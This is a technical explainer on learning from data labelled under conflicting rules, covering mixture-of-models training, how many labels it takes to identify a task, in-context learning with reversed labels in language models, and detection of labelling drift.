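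In the equal pool of A and R, types 1 and 3 always get the same label and types 1 and 8 always get opposite ones. Nine such comparisons, linking all ten types, are enough to sort them into two groups, 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. The learner then knows that one team flags the first group and the other team flags the second, but not which team is A (a global flip). One labelled message from a known team is enough to tell which is which. For teams A and B, a learner also needs pairs in which both messages are of disputed types. Only 12% of pairs contain two different disputed types, so the separation takes more data.

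With more than two teams, pairs can fail to distinguish one set of teams from another. Suppose four equally common teams disagree only about types 4, 5 and 6. One team flags none of these, and each of the others flags a different two. In a second set of four equally common teams, one flags all three types and each of the others flags a different one. In both sets, for any two of the disputed types, a quarter of the teams flag both, a quarter flag only the first, a quarter flag only the second, and a quarter flag neither, so the pair statistics are identical. Episodes that contain all three types do separate the sets, because every team in the first flags an even number of the three types and every team in the second flags an odd number.

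### Letting the models compete for examples

An algorithm has to find the grouping and learn the rules at the same time. Su and colleagues proposed a method that uses two neural networks. The "mapping" network has several branches, each of which learns one task. The "deconfusing" network takes an input and its label and assigns the example to a branch. The two networks train in alternation. First, each branch trains on the examples currently assigned to it. Then the branches stay fixed while the deconfusing network learns to assign each example to the branch whose prediction is closest to the label.

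This method works on single examples, so the limit above applies to it. Su and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. If two branches fit two tasks perfectly, they can exchange their answers at any input and still have zero loss, although neither branch then represents a real task. Su and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to learn continuous functions to rule out most such exchanges. Their method still sometimes found continuous curves that fitted the data but were not the original ones. They fixed this with a "warm-up" that used five examples per task to initialize the networks.

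Zhang and colleagues, a group that shares several members with the earlier one, replaced the deconfusing network with a simple comparison of losses and allowed episodes of more than one example. Their method, Open-ended Supervised Learning (OSL), keeps K models and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an episode of n labelled examples that share a task.
2. Compute each model's average loss on the episode.
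3. Train only the model with the lowest loss.

A model that does slightly better on one team's episodes receives more of them and so improves further on them. An episode that contradicts what a model has already learnt raises that model's loss, so the episode tends to go to a different model.

Zhang and colleagues derive this from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for data with hidden groups that alternates between estimating which group produced each observation and refitting the groups. Suppose an episode contains two messages. Model 1 gives their actual labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and model 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.4, so the products are 0.72 and 0.08. If the models are equally likely beforehand, ordinary EM assigns 90% of the episode to model 1 and 10% to model 2. OSL uses a variant called hard EM, which assigns the whole episode to model 1.

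Episode size matters here for the same reason that pairs mattered before. With single examples from A and R, a model that flags everything and a model that flags nothing together reach zero loss on the pool, because one of them always predicts the given label. Neither has learnt anything about A. An episode that contains a flagged type 1 and an unflagged type 8 rules out this solution, because neither model gets both right.

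Suppose labels are error-free, every combination of inputs can occur in an episode, and K models together achieve zero loss on all episodes. If episodes contain at least K examples, then for each team, at least one model must match the team's rule exactly. Otherwise every model would be wrong on some input for that team, and an episode containing one such input for each model would fit none of them. With two models, episodes of two examples are therefore enough. Low loss on a finite file guarantees less, since the file won't contain every combination. Training may also fail to find the solution, because a model that starts out better on everything can fit every episode best and end up learning the average.

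### How many models does the pool need?

Zhang and colleagues measure the conflict in a dataset by its mapping rank, R, the smallest number of functions such that every example agrees with at least one of them. Data without conflicts have R = 1. The pool of teams A and B has R = 2, since type 4 occurs with both labels.

Their first theorem shows that learning requires K ≥ R, because with fewer models than the mapping rank, some examples fit none of the models. The number of teams can be much larger than R, because teams whose labels never conflict can share a model. Zhang and colleagues also say that K ≥ R "suffices" in general, but the theorem doesn't prove this, and the example with ten message types contradicts it. When the mail from teams A, B and R is pooled, there are only two labels, so a model that flags everything and a model that flags nothing together fit every example, and the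 mapping rank is 2. But the three teams have three different rules, so two models are not enough to serve them all. In general, R is the largest number of different labels that any one input has, and for yes-or-no labels it never exceeds 2.

Real inputs such as photographs rarely repeat exactly. If no input occurs twice in a file, a single function could in principle fit every label, so the file has R = 1 even if it mixes several tasks. R is therefore useful for describing the tasks behind the data, but a learner cannot compute it by counting conflicts in the file. Su and colleagues suggest instead increasing the number of tasks until the training loss stops falling, then keeping the smallest number that reaches the minimum. On their three-curve problem, the loss was 0.785 with one function, 0.242 with two and 0.002 with three. On the two-curve problem, it was 0.002 with either two or three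 functions, so the rule picks two. This method requires a complete training run for each number tried.

### What the error bound covers

The second theorem in *Subjective Learning for Open-Ended Data* bounds the expected error on new data by the training error plus three terms, each for a different source of error from limited sampling. The training data consist of m episodes with n examples each.

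- The domain estimation error arises because a limited number of episodes may not represent the tasks in their true proportions. It shrinks as m grows.
- The instance estimation error arises because each model learns its rule from a limited number of examples. Either more episodes or larger ones reduce it.
- The subjective estimation error arises because the model with the lowest loss on a small episode may not be the best one for the task. Only larger episodes reduce it.

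The third term is the new one, and it formalises the need for grouping. Leaving out the part that depends on how complex the models are, it is

2 · √(ln(24m/η) / n) + 2/n

where η is the probability that the bound fails. Because m appears in the numerator, collecting more episodes makes this term slightly worse.

Losses in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With n = 2, the last fraction alone is 1. With 250 episodes and η = 0.05, n must reach 51 before the expression falls below 1, and including the omitted complexity part for a neural network would make the required n much larger. Zhang and colleagues used episodes of one or two examples. They acknowledge the gap and attribute it to their tasks being easy to tell apart. The theorem shows what makes separation hard but can't explain why such small episodes worked.

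The theorem's error guarantee also assumes a favourable test, in which someone has already picked the best of the K models for each task. Picking the right model for a new client whose possible rules are known takes labelled examples.

### Three mixed curves

Zhang and colleagues' simplest experiment mixed three functions of x between −2 and 2: a V shape, a wave and a logarithmic curve. They drew 250 episodes, each made up of two points from one randomly chosen function. An ordinary network learnt the average of the three functions. MAML, which learns a starting point from which a model can adapt quickly to a task, fitted the left half of the curves but failed on the right half, where they differ more.

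OSL failed with K = 2 and recovered all three functions accurately with K = 3. With K = 4 it also recovered them and left one network unused, so guessing too many models did no harm here.

When each episode had only one point, some networks swapped curves partway along, as Su and colleagues had described. Two networks can do this wherever their curves cross, because neither has to jump. Episodes of two points prevent these swaps because the three curves have different values at nearly every x, so each of the three networks must match exactly one of them there. If two networks swapped curves at a crossing, neither would fit both points of an episode with one point on each side. The single-point run also had fewer points in total, 250 instead of 500, but a shortage of data would not by itself cause swaps. In a run with 50 episodes of two points, the learnt curves mainly became less accurate.

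### Images with two or three kinds of label

The larger experiments use images with several correct labels, and the learner receives one of them at random. Colored MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits in eight colours, labelled by digit or by colour. Fashion Product Images has 15,000 pictures of clothes and accessories, labelled by gender, category or colour. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 photographs, each labelled with either one of 100 classes, such as "bee", or one of 20 superclasses, such as "insects". The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for three methods. The single model learns to split probability between the correct labels and returns its two or three most probable ones. The last column is for ordinary multi-task training, in which every label comes with its task.

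| Labels | Single model, several answers | OSL | Tasks known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit | 3.04 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| Colored MNIST, colour | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Fashion, gender | 22.80 | 7.87 | 7.14 |
| Fashion, category | 18.02 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Fashion, colour | 33.15 | 12.85 | 11.04 |
| CIFAR-100, superclass | 27.35 | 21.40 | 21.11 |
| CIFAR-100, class | 31.20 | 25.05 | 25.08 |

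OSL comes within two percentage points of training with known tasks and beats the single model on every row. It also has lower error than two methods that treat the unseen labels as missing data and try to fill them in. On the Fashion colours, those methods were wrong 34% and 64% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also report how often OSL sent examples from one task to different models. This "subjective error" was 0 on Fashion and about 1% on CIFAR-100. On the digits of Colored MNIST, it was 0.10%, against 0.09% for the single model, although they state that OSL beat all baselines on both measures. The difference is too small to matter. A learner that sends every example to the same model also scores 0, so subjective error is informative only alongside the error rates.

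Su and colleagues had found much the same in 2020 on similar versions of the first two datasets. Their method labelled 99.3% of the colours and 97.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.2% and 98.2% when the tasks were known. Ordinary training on the mixture reached only 39.3% and 52.5%. No single answer can be both a colour and a digit, so those two scores could not add up to more than 100%. On the fashion images, which each had three correct labels, ordinary training reached 23.6%, 42.6% and 29.2%, a total of 95.4%. The conflict between tasks therefore accounts for nearly all of ordinary training's errors.

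Single examples were enough to separate the tasks in Colored MNIST and Fashion because each label belongs to only one task. "Red" can only be a colour and "seven" can only be a digit, so a label identifies its task once the learner has worked out which labels belong together. It can work this out because red digits are never also labelled "blue" but are often labelled "seven". The superclass and class names in CIFAR-100 don't overlap either. These results don't conflict with the proof that single examples cannot separate a rule from its reversal, as with Teams A and R, which use the same two labels for everything, so a label doesn't identify its task.

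None of these classification experiments tests separation when two tasks use the same labels in conflicting ways. A closer test would swap "three" and "eight" in half of the data, and it would need episodes of at least two images. Of the experiments actually run, the curve experiment comes closest, since any number could belong to any of the three functions.

Both groups also used networks that had already learnt visual features, Su and colleagues for the fashion pictures and Zhang and colleagues for CIFAR-100. Su and colleagues report that their algorithm struggled to learn such features and separate the tasks at the same time.

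The later workshop paper by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), *Subjective Learning for Conflicting Data*, replaces "open-ended" in the title with "conflicting" and describes the experiments as using synthetic data. A further version is titled *A method of supervised learning from conflicting data with hidden contexts*. The narrower titles fit the evidence better, because in every experiment described here the researchers mixed the tasks themselves, using clean labels and a small number of distinct tasks.

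### Comparing examples instead of labels

The names of the classes can change from one group of examples to the next, so a model cannot rely on a fixed label such as "red". Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualizing Multiple Tasks via Learning to Decompose*, handle this by looking at which examples share a label. If red boots and red sandals are in one class and yellow boots are in another, the labeller was sorting by colour, whatever the classes are called. If the red and yellow boots share a class instead, the labeller was sorting by type of shoe.

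The LeadNet system learns several ways of measuring the similarity of two images. Given a small set of labelled images, it forms triplets of two images from one class and one from another, and uses them to decide how much weight to give each kind of similarity. It then uses those weights to classify new images from the same set. This is the earlier pairwise comparison applied to photographs, and it has the same limitation. It cannot tell whether team A or team R did the labelling, because any two messages that share a label under one team's rule also share one under the other's, which makes the comparisons identical.

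Ye and colleagues distinguish sets that follow a single criterion from sets that mix several. In a mixed set, the other examples no longer indicate which criterion a given label follows, so during training LeadNet infers it from each image and its own label, as Su and colleagues' deconfusing network does. This again depends on labels such as "red" and "boots" being different words.

### Clients as ready-made groups

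In federated learning, the data often comes already grouped. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own examples and send only the changes to the model, not the data, to a central server, which averages them. If the clients follow different labelling rules, averaging their changes causes the same conflict as pooling their examples in one file. But all the examples on one client usually come from one source, so they amount to one large episode.

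Clustered federated learning uses this to train a separate model for each group of clients. In one version, the server sends K models to every client. Each client computes every model's loss on its own labelled data, trains the model with the lowest loss and returns the update. The server then averages updates only among clients that chose the same model. This is hard EM with the client's whole dataset as the episode. The wrong model is much less likely to be chosen when a client has hundreds of examples than when an episode has two, but the server has to send K times as much data as it would for a single model.

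Another version compares the changes themselves. The server first trains one shared model until the average change is close to zero. If all the clients follow one rule that the model can express, their individual changes are then close to zero too. If half follow team A and half follow team B, the individual changes remain but cancel out in the average. In a model with a separate weight for each message type, A's clients still raise the weights for types 4 and 5 and lower those for types 6 and 7, while B's clients make equal and opposite changes. The server can therefore split the clients by the direction of their changes without seeing any labels.

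Differences between clients' changes or losses are easier to interpret when the input distributions are identical. If clients also receive different kinds of mail, that alone can cause such differences, and the server may separate clients that could have shared a model. Each unnecessary split leaves the models with fewer examples to learn from. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to giving each known task its own model. When the source of each example is known, sharing part of a model is a possible compromise. In *Overcoming Conflicting Data when Updating a Neural Semantic Parser* (2020), for example, the old and new versions of a labelling scheme have separate output layers on top of shared ones.

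Clustering also assumes that each client follows one rule throughout. If a support office changes its policy halfway through the year, the labels on its older and newer messages conflict, and neither the lowest loss nor the average change describes the office correctly. A client that joins with no labelled data cannot compute a loss or a change, so the server has no basis for choosing its cluster.

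## How many labelled examples does it take to recognise the task?

A program that already knows the labelling rules of teams A and B can identify which one a new client follows from a single correct label, but only if the two rules disagree on that message. The number of labels it needs therefore depends on how often the rules disagree.

### Waiting for a disputed message

A random message falls where the rules disagree with probability δ. After n random examples, the program is still undecided only if all n fell where the rules agree, which has probability

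(1 − δ)ⁿ

To push this below a chosen failure probability α, n must be at least ln α / ln(1 − δ).

| Disagreement rate δ | Examples for a 95% chance of a decision | Examples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (teams A and R) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 (teams A and B) | 6 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |

These labels give the program no information about which task it has until the first disputed message, whose label identifies the task with certainty.

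An undecided program can still guess, and it will guess right half the time, so its expected error on new messages is (δ/2) · (1 − δ)ⁿ. With no labels, this equals the earlier minimum of δ/2. Six labels reduce it from 20% to about 0.9% for teams A and B. At δ = 0.01, the rules disagree so rarely that six labels leave the program undecided 94% of the time, but confusing them causes few errors, so its expected error is still under 0.5%.

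### More than two candidate rules

Now suppose there are K candidate rules, and let δ be the smallest disagreement rate between the client's rule and any other candidate. Each wrong rule survives n random examples with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). There are fewer than K wrong rules, so the probability that any of them survives is less than K · e^(−δn). That is below α once

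n ≥ ln(K/α) / δ

With δ = 0.4 and α = 0.05, recognising the task takes 14 examples when there are ten candidates and 25 when there are a thousand, so a hundredfold increase in candidates less than doubles the number of examples needed.

The formula can overestimate the number of examples needed because it adds up the survival probabilities as if no two wrong rules ever survived together. Among the 1,024 possible rules for ten message types, the closest ones differ on a single type, so δ = 0.1 and the formula gives 100 examples. But the program needs only one example of each type, and 51 random examples include every type with a probability of 95%. Since every possible rule is a candidate here, learning a rule from scratch also takes 51 examples, compared with six for choosing between A's rule and B's.

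### Choosing which messages to label

If the program can choose which messages to have labelled, one label on type 4 is enough to tell A from B. With team R as a third candidate, two labels are enough. If the client flags type 4, it follows A. If not, a label on type 1 is enough to tell B, which flags type 1, from R, which doesn't.

In the worst case, a yes-or-no label eliminates at most half of the remaining candidates, so guaranteeing a decision among K rules takes at least log₂ K labels. For the 1,024 rules, that is ten labels, and asking about each type once is enough. Halving isn't always possible. If there are ten candidates and each flags a different single type, a "no" eliminates only one, and the program may need nine labels.

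Picking only disputed messages has a drawback if the list of candidates is incomplete. Suppose the client follows A's rule except that it also wants type 9 flagged. A label on a type 4 message points to A, so the program stops. Random examples would eventually include a type 9 message, and its label would contradict both A and B.

### When some labels are wrong

So far, a single label could permanently eliminate a candidate rule. If clients sometimes make mistakes, one wrong label would eliminate the correct rule. Using Bayes' rule, we can instead let each label shift the odds of each candidate.

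Take teams A and R, and suppose a label is wrong with probability ε = 0.2, whatever the message. A label that matches A's rule has probability 0.8 if the client follows A and 0.2 if it follows R, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4. A label that matches R's rule multiplies them by 1/4. If a labels match A and r match R,

odds of A against R after the labels = odds before × ((1 − ε)/ε)^(a − r)

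Only the lead, a − r, matters. Five labels to two count for as much as three to nothing.

If the two rules start out equally likely, a lead of three labels makes the odds 4³ = 64 to 1 in favour of the leading rule, or 98.5%. Suppose the program collects labels until either rule leads by three. Each label moves the lead towards the correct rule with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, an average gain of 0.6 per label. The program stops at the correct rule in 64 cases out of 65, so the correct rule's average lead at that point is 3 × 63/65, or about 2.9. Dividing by 0.6 gives an average of 4.8 labels. A program that fixed the number of labels in advance and went by the majority would need 11 to be equally reliable.

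For teams A and B, labels on undisputed types leave the odds unchanged. Only four in ten random messages are of a disputed type, so the average number of labels needed rises to about 12. More noise raises it further. If a fraction ε of labels are wrong, each disputed label changes the log-odds by an average of (1 − 2ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.83 at 20% noise and 0.08 at 40%. At 50% the change is zero, so no number of labels helps.

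The starting odds also affect how many labels are needed. If the program begins at 99 to 1 in favour of A and the client follows R, R needs a lead of seven labels before the odds pass 64 to 1 in R's favour. If R's rule isn't among the candidates, the program can never identify it and will treat the client as someone on team A who makes many mistakes.

### Labelled examples in a prompt

A language model predicts how a text continues. If a prompt lists a dozen film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabelled review, the model usually continues with one of those two words. This is called in-context learning. The examples change the model's prediction but not its parameters, the numbers set during training.

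*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes recognising the task as approximate Bayesian inference. The many tasks seen in training act as a prior, and the prompt narrows down which one is at hand. If the prompt resembles the training data, an optimal predictor gives the same answers as a learner that applies Bayes' rule explicitly, even though the model doesn't do so. The model also inherits whatever the training data made likely or unlikely.

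Reversing the labels tests how many examples a learner needs to recognise the task. If every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", the usual rule and the demonstrated rule disagree on every input. A learner that knew both rules and trusted the labels would therefore need only one example to tell which rule applies.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two things a model might do with the examples. In "task recognition", the model identifies the kind of task from the inputs and labels, without using which label goes with which input, and applies what it learnt in training. In "task learning", it learns the mapping from the pairs. "Task recognition" is therefore narrower than "recognising a task" in the ordinary sense. A model capable only of task recognition in the paper's sense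 could not tell teams A, B and R apart, because they differ only in which messages they flag.

### Random labels and reversed labels, 2022 to 2024

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. They concluded that the models rely little on the pairing of inputs and labels.

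However, random labels are a weak test of that. With two labels, a random one matches the usual rule half the time and the reversed rule half the time, so on average neither rule gains a lead. A Bayesian learner whose prior favours the usual rule would mostly keep using it. Among 16 random labels, one rule will typically lead by about four matches by chance, which a strong prior can outweigh.

Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, then lost nearly 10% in classification, though it still did better than with no examples. Making every label wrong comes closer to a reversal, but some of the datasets have more than two labels, and in those, wrong labels could fit more than one alternative rule.

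Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models on six two-label tasks in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They put 16 examples per label in the prompt and flipped the labels on a growing share of the examples, until all were flipped. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that perfectly followed a complete reversal would score 0%.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. There were two possible answers, so it gave the reversed label the other 77.5% of the time. PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31%. Smaller models barely changed, and no model in the original GPT-3 family, including the one with 175 billion parameters, dropped clearly below 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of the labels emerges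 as models get larger.

A strong prior alone can't plausibly explain the models whose predictions didn't change. If each of the 32 examples multiplied the odds of the reversed rule by 4, the prior would have to favour the usual rule by more than 10¹⁹ to 1 to outweigh them. Either those models updated much less on each label, or the reversed rule was effectively not among their candidate rules.

Instruction tuning trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance. Yet when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", it learnt the mapping better than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning improves the learning of new mappings but increases reliance on word meanings by more. But text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned, so that conclusion cannot hold for every kind of instruction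 tuning.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training the model on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels is a partial remedy. Instruction tuning had weakened the model's ability to follow flipped labels, and symbol tuning restored it, although the training contained no flipped labels.

Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels, and abstract ones such as digits, but not reversed labels, on 16 datasets and three model families. Accuracy with random labels stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with the usual labels. Learning from the input-label pairs therefore improved with scale even when the labels had no familiar meaning to override.

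Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disputed both earlier conclusions in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt, and recorded the probability of each label as well as the top answer. Random labels clearly made the models less certain, even where accuracy hardly changed. In a separate test, most of the models learnt to tell which of two authors had written a private message, a task that could not have been in their training data.

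With flipped labels, the models did better than guessing, and smaller models changed their predictions too. But the predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap levelled off with more examples. Model size had no consistent effect on the gap. From the 7-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMa-2, it shrank by about two-thirds on film reviews but grew by a third on news topics. Meaningless labels took more examples to learn than ordinary labels but fewer than flipped ones.

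Kossen and colleagues disagree with Wei and colleagues partly because they use a much stricter standard for overriding a prior. Wei and colleagues asked whether the model gives the reversed label most of the time, while Kossen and colleagues asked whether it becomes as sure of the reversed rule as of the usual one.

Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models favoured whichever rule came last. The order should make no difference under the formula above, where only the lead matters, but that formula assumes that one rule applies throughout. A learner that allowed for a change of rule would rightly give more weight to recent labels.

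*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how model size affects in-context learning. In its simplest model, labels are weighted sums of input features, and a small network can use only the r most important feature directions. Noise in the remaining directions can affect a larger network but not the small one. On this account, following wrong labels is a weakness of large models.

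The theory fits random label errors better than a full reversal. In this simplest model, predictions are proportional to the labels in the prompt, so changing the sign of every label changes the sign of every prediction, in small networks as well as large ones. The model lacks the built-in preference for one direction of the labels that flipped-label experiments are designed to overcome.

### What newer models do

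The models in these early experiments are now old. The clearest recent measurements come from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which tested four Qwen3 models that had not been instruction-tuned. Each prompt had twelve examples, six per class, for tasks such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food. The models saw each prompt once with the natural label words and once with the two label words swapped.

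The log-odds of the label that fits the examples against the other label were measured once with natural labels and once with exchanged ones. Half the sum of the two measurements, R, is the part that follows the examples. Half the difference, P, is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The log-odds are therefore R + P with natural labels and R − P with exchanged ones. This resembles Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale, with R as the evidence and P as the prior.

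| Parameters | Average log-odds for the reversed label | Equivalent odds | P/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.03 | 0.97 to 1 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | +0.14 | 1.15 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | +0.35 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | +1.05 | 2.9 to 1 | 0.73 |

Both parts grow with model size, but R grows faster, so larger models follow reversed labels more readily even though word meanings also influence them more strongly. The change is gradual and happens at sizes that Wei and colleagues would have called small.

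The figures for the largest model imply that R is about 3.9. If this is spread evenly over twelve examples, each label multiplies the odds by about 1.4. A Bayesian learner would update by that much if it expected roughly four labels in ten to be wrong. The labels in the prompt were all consistent, so the model learns far less from them than it could.

Gao and Gao also looked for the parts of the network responsible by removing attention heads one at a time. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Removing some of them increased the influence of word meanings, so those heads normally reduce it. Their combined effect rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the log-odds for the reversed label rose with it. Four sizes of one model family are not enough to establish that the heads' growing effect causes the trend.

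In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied both R and P by about 2.5. Their ratio stayed the same, so tuning made the model's predictions more confident without changing which of the two tended to determine the answer. In Flan-PaLM, by contrast, tuning increased the influence of word meanings more than that of the labelled examples.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reaches a much more negative conclusion, that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero across eight models and eight tasks. But this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and its reversal, which is impossible, so even a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score zero.

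In the same work, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled film reviews with 90% accuracy without examples, so it gave the reversed label about 10% of the time. With eight reversed examples, the largest number tried, that share rose to 52.6%. Most of the increase came after the first example. Each prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which supports the usual rule.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result, that every model tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learnt tasks with flipped labels. Its test was more lenient, because a model passed if examples improved its score on the flipped labels at all, even if it still gave the usual label most of the time. Some flips also changed only part of the rule, such as replacing "hate" with "non-hate" where "neutral" was a third option.

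Models can do badly when the usual answer is tied to the wording of a question. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. They did very poorly when given examples only in the prompt, but much better when their parameters were updated on such examples.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a Bayesian model to flipped labels for financial news. The fitted model predicted how likely the language model was to give the flipped label under new combinations of prompt length and direct changes to the network's internal state. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the observed probabilities. It took substantially more examples to get the language model to flip labels than to adopt a persona.

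In a related formula in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, because examples in one context overlap in what they reveal. The model tips towards a hypothesis after

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

examples, where b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, measures the overlap (it isn't the failure probability used earlier). Take a prior of 99 to 1 against the rule and labels that would each multiply the odds by 4 if they were independent. With no overlap, the tipping point comes between the third and fourth example. With α = 0.5 it comes at the eleventh. Both the prior and the overlap can therefore delay a switch, and a single experiment with a fixed number of examples can't separate them.

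Comparing reversed with correct labels can also reveal a prior too weak to show up otherwise. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) asked models to name the kind of disturbance applied to their activations. Without examples, Gemma4-31B showed no preference for the correct labels. With examples, its results differed slightly between correct and reversed labels, so it may have a weak preference for the correct ones.

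### Why the results conflict

The table puts the main results next to each other. "Follows" means that the model gives the label that fits the reversed examples.

| Study | Model | Instruction-tuned | Examples | Result with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3, up to 175 billion | no | 32 | about 50% at best |
| Wei and colleagues | text-davinci-002, size unpublished | yes | 32 | follows 77.5% of the time |
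| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, up to 540 billion | no | 32 | follows up to 69% of the time |
| Wei and colleagues | Flan-PaLM, up to 540 billion | yes | 32 | no better than guessing |
| Kossen and colleagues | LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon, 7 to 70 billion | some | up to the prompt limit | better than guessing, with less certainty |
| Krishna Kumar | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | yes | 8 | follows 52.6% of the time on film reviews |
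| Gao and Gao | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | no | 12 | undecided on average |
| Gao and Gao | Qwen3, 8 billion | no | 12 | favours the reversed label by 2.9 to 1 |

Model size matters within a family, but no size threshold holds across families. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters leans towards the reversed rule after 12 examples, while GPT-3 with 175 billion didn't after 32. The newer model probably benefits from different training, though the tasks also differed. The effect of instruction tuning seems to depend on the kind of tuning. The number of examples explains some of the pessimism about small models, since Krishna Kumar's test stopped at eight examples, when the answers were still changing.

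The choice of examples also matters, as it did for teams A and B. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories, with the 8 to 20 most similar labelled texts in each prompt. In one test they gave every category definition a different label name, so the definitions contradicted the usual names. When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned model, hardly ever followed the new scheme (F1 about 0.02). When the examples carried the new labels too, its F1 scores rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Swapping two labels in the examples also redirected Llama-3.3-70B's predictions, and the original definitions only partly counteracted this.

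A 7-billion-parameter model can thus adopt an unfamiliar labelling without any change to its parameters, but the retrieved examples made this easy. In one of the three datasets, the most common label covered 76% of the retrieved texts on average, so a program that copied the majority label would often be right. In tests with the original labels, such copying recovered 74% to 93% of the accuracy that Mistral gained from the examples on two of the datasets. The model can copy a neighbour's label without recognising that the rule has changed. With randomly chosen examples, it has to apply the reversal to texts very different from those in the prompt.

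## How can a changed labelling rule be detected over time or between datasets?

People often check some of the answers a program gives in use and record the correct labels. If the client then changes its policy, the program will usually make more mistakes on the checked messages. Most detectors monitor the error rate for this rise, while a smaller group of methods compares old and new labels on similar inputs. Both approaches need labels, because unlabelled inputs have the same distribution under both rules.

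### Monitoring the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, treats the program's mistakes like the results of tossing a biased coin. It carries out these steps after each new label:

1. Compute the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i), where i is the number of labels.
2. Record the values of p and s at the point where their sum has been lowest. Call these p_min and s_min.
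3. If pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min, issue a warning and start storing examples.
4. If pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min, declare a drift, train a new model on the stored examples and start counting again.

Suppose a program has made 100 mistakes in its first 1,000 messages, and p + s is at its lowest so far. Then p_min is 0.1 and s_min is about 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.1285. If the client's policy reverses completely, the program is wrong on 90% of messages. On average, the warning comes after 12 more labels. After 24, the program has made about 122 mistakes in 1,024 messages, so p + s is 0.129 and DDM signals drift.

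A small change takes much longer to detect. If the error rate rises from 10% to 14%, DDM needs roughly 1,150 more labels. If it rises to only 12.5%, DDM will typically never detect the drift, because p levels off at 0.125 while s keeps shrinking.

DDM also detects changes more slowly as its history grows, because each new mistake has less effect on the average. After 10,000 messages at 10% error, a full reversal takes about 75 labels to detect instead of 24. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes two variants that address DDM's weaknesses. RDDM discards old examples and recalculates its statistics from recent ones. EDDM monitors the number of messages between mistakes, which helps it detect gradual changes but makes it more sensitive to noise.

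ADWIN, from 2007, chooses the length of its own history. It keeps a window of recent results and considers different ways to split the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. For parts with n₀ and n₁ results, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/η) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and η is a chosen limit on false alarms. With η = 0.002, a common setting, and 1,000 old results at 10% error, ADWIN needs about 12 new labels to detect a full reversal. But the threshold can't fall below 0.085 with so few old results, so a rise of four percentage points would typically go unnoticed however long it lasted. (Common implementations use a somewhat tighter formula.)

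### Rule changes that leave the error rate the same

Suppose the program flags types 1 to 4, while the client wants types 1 to 5 flagged. The program is wrong on type 5, which makes up 10% of messages. The client then decides it wants only types 1 to 3 flagged. The program is now right about type 5 but wrong about type 4, so its error rate is still 10%, even though the correct label has changed for 20% of messages.

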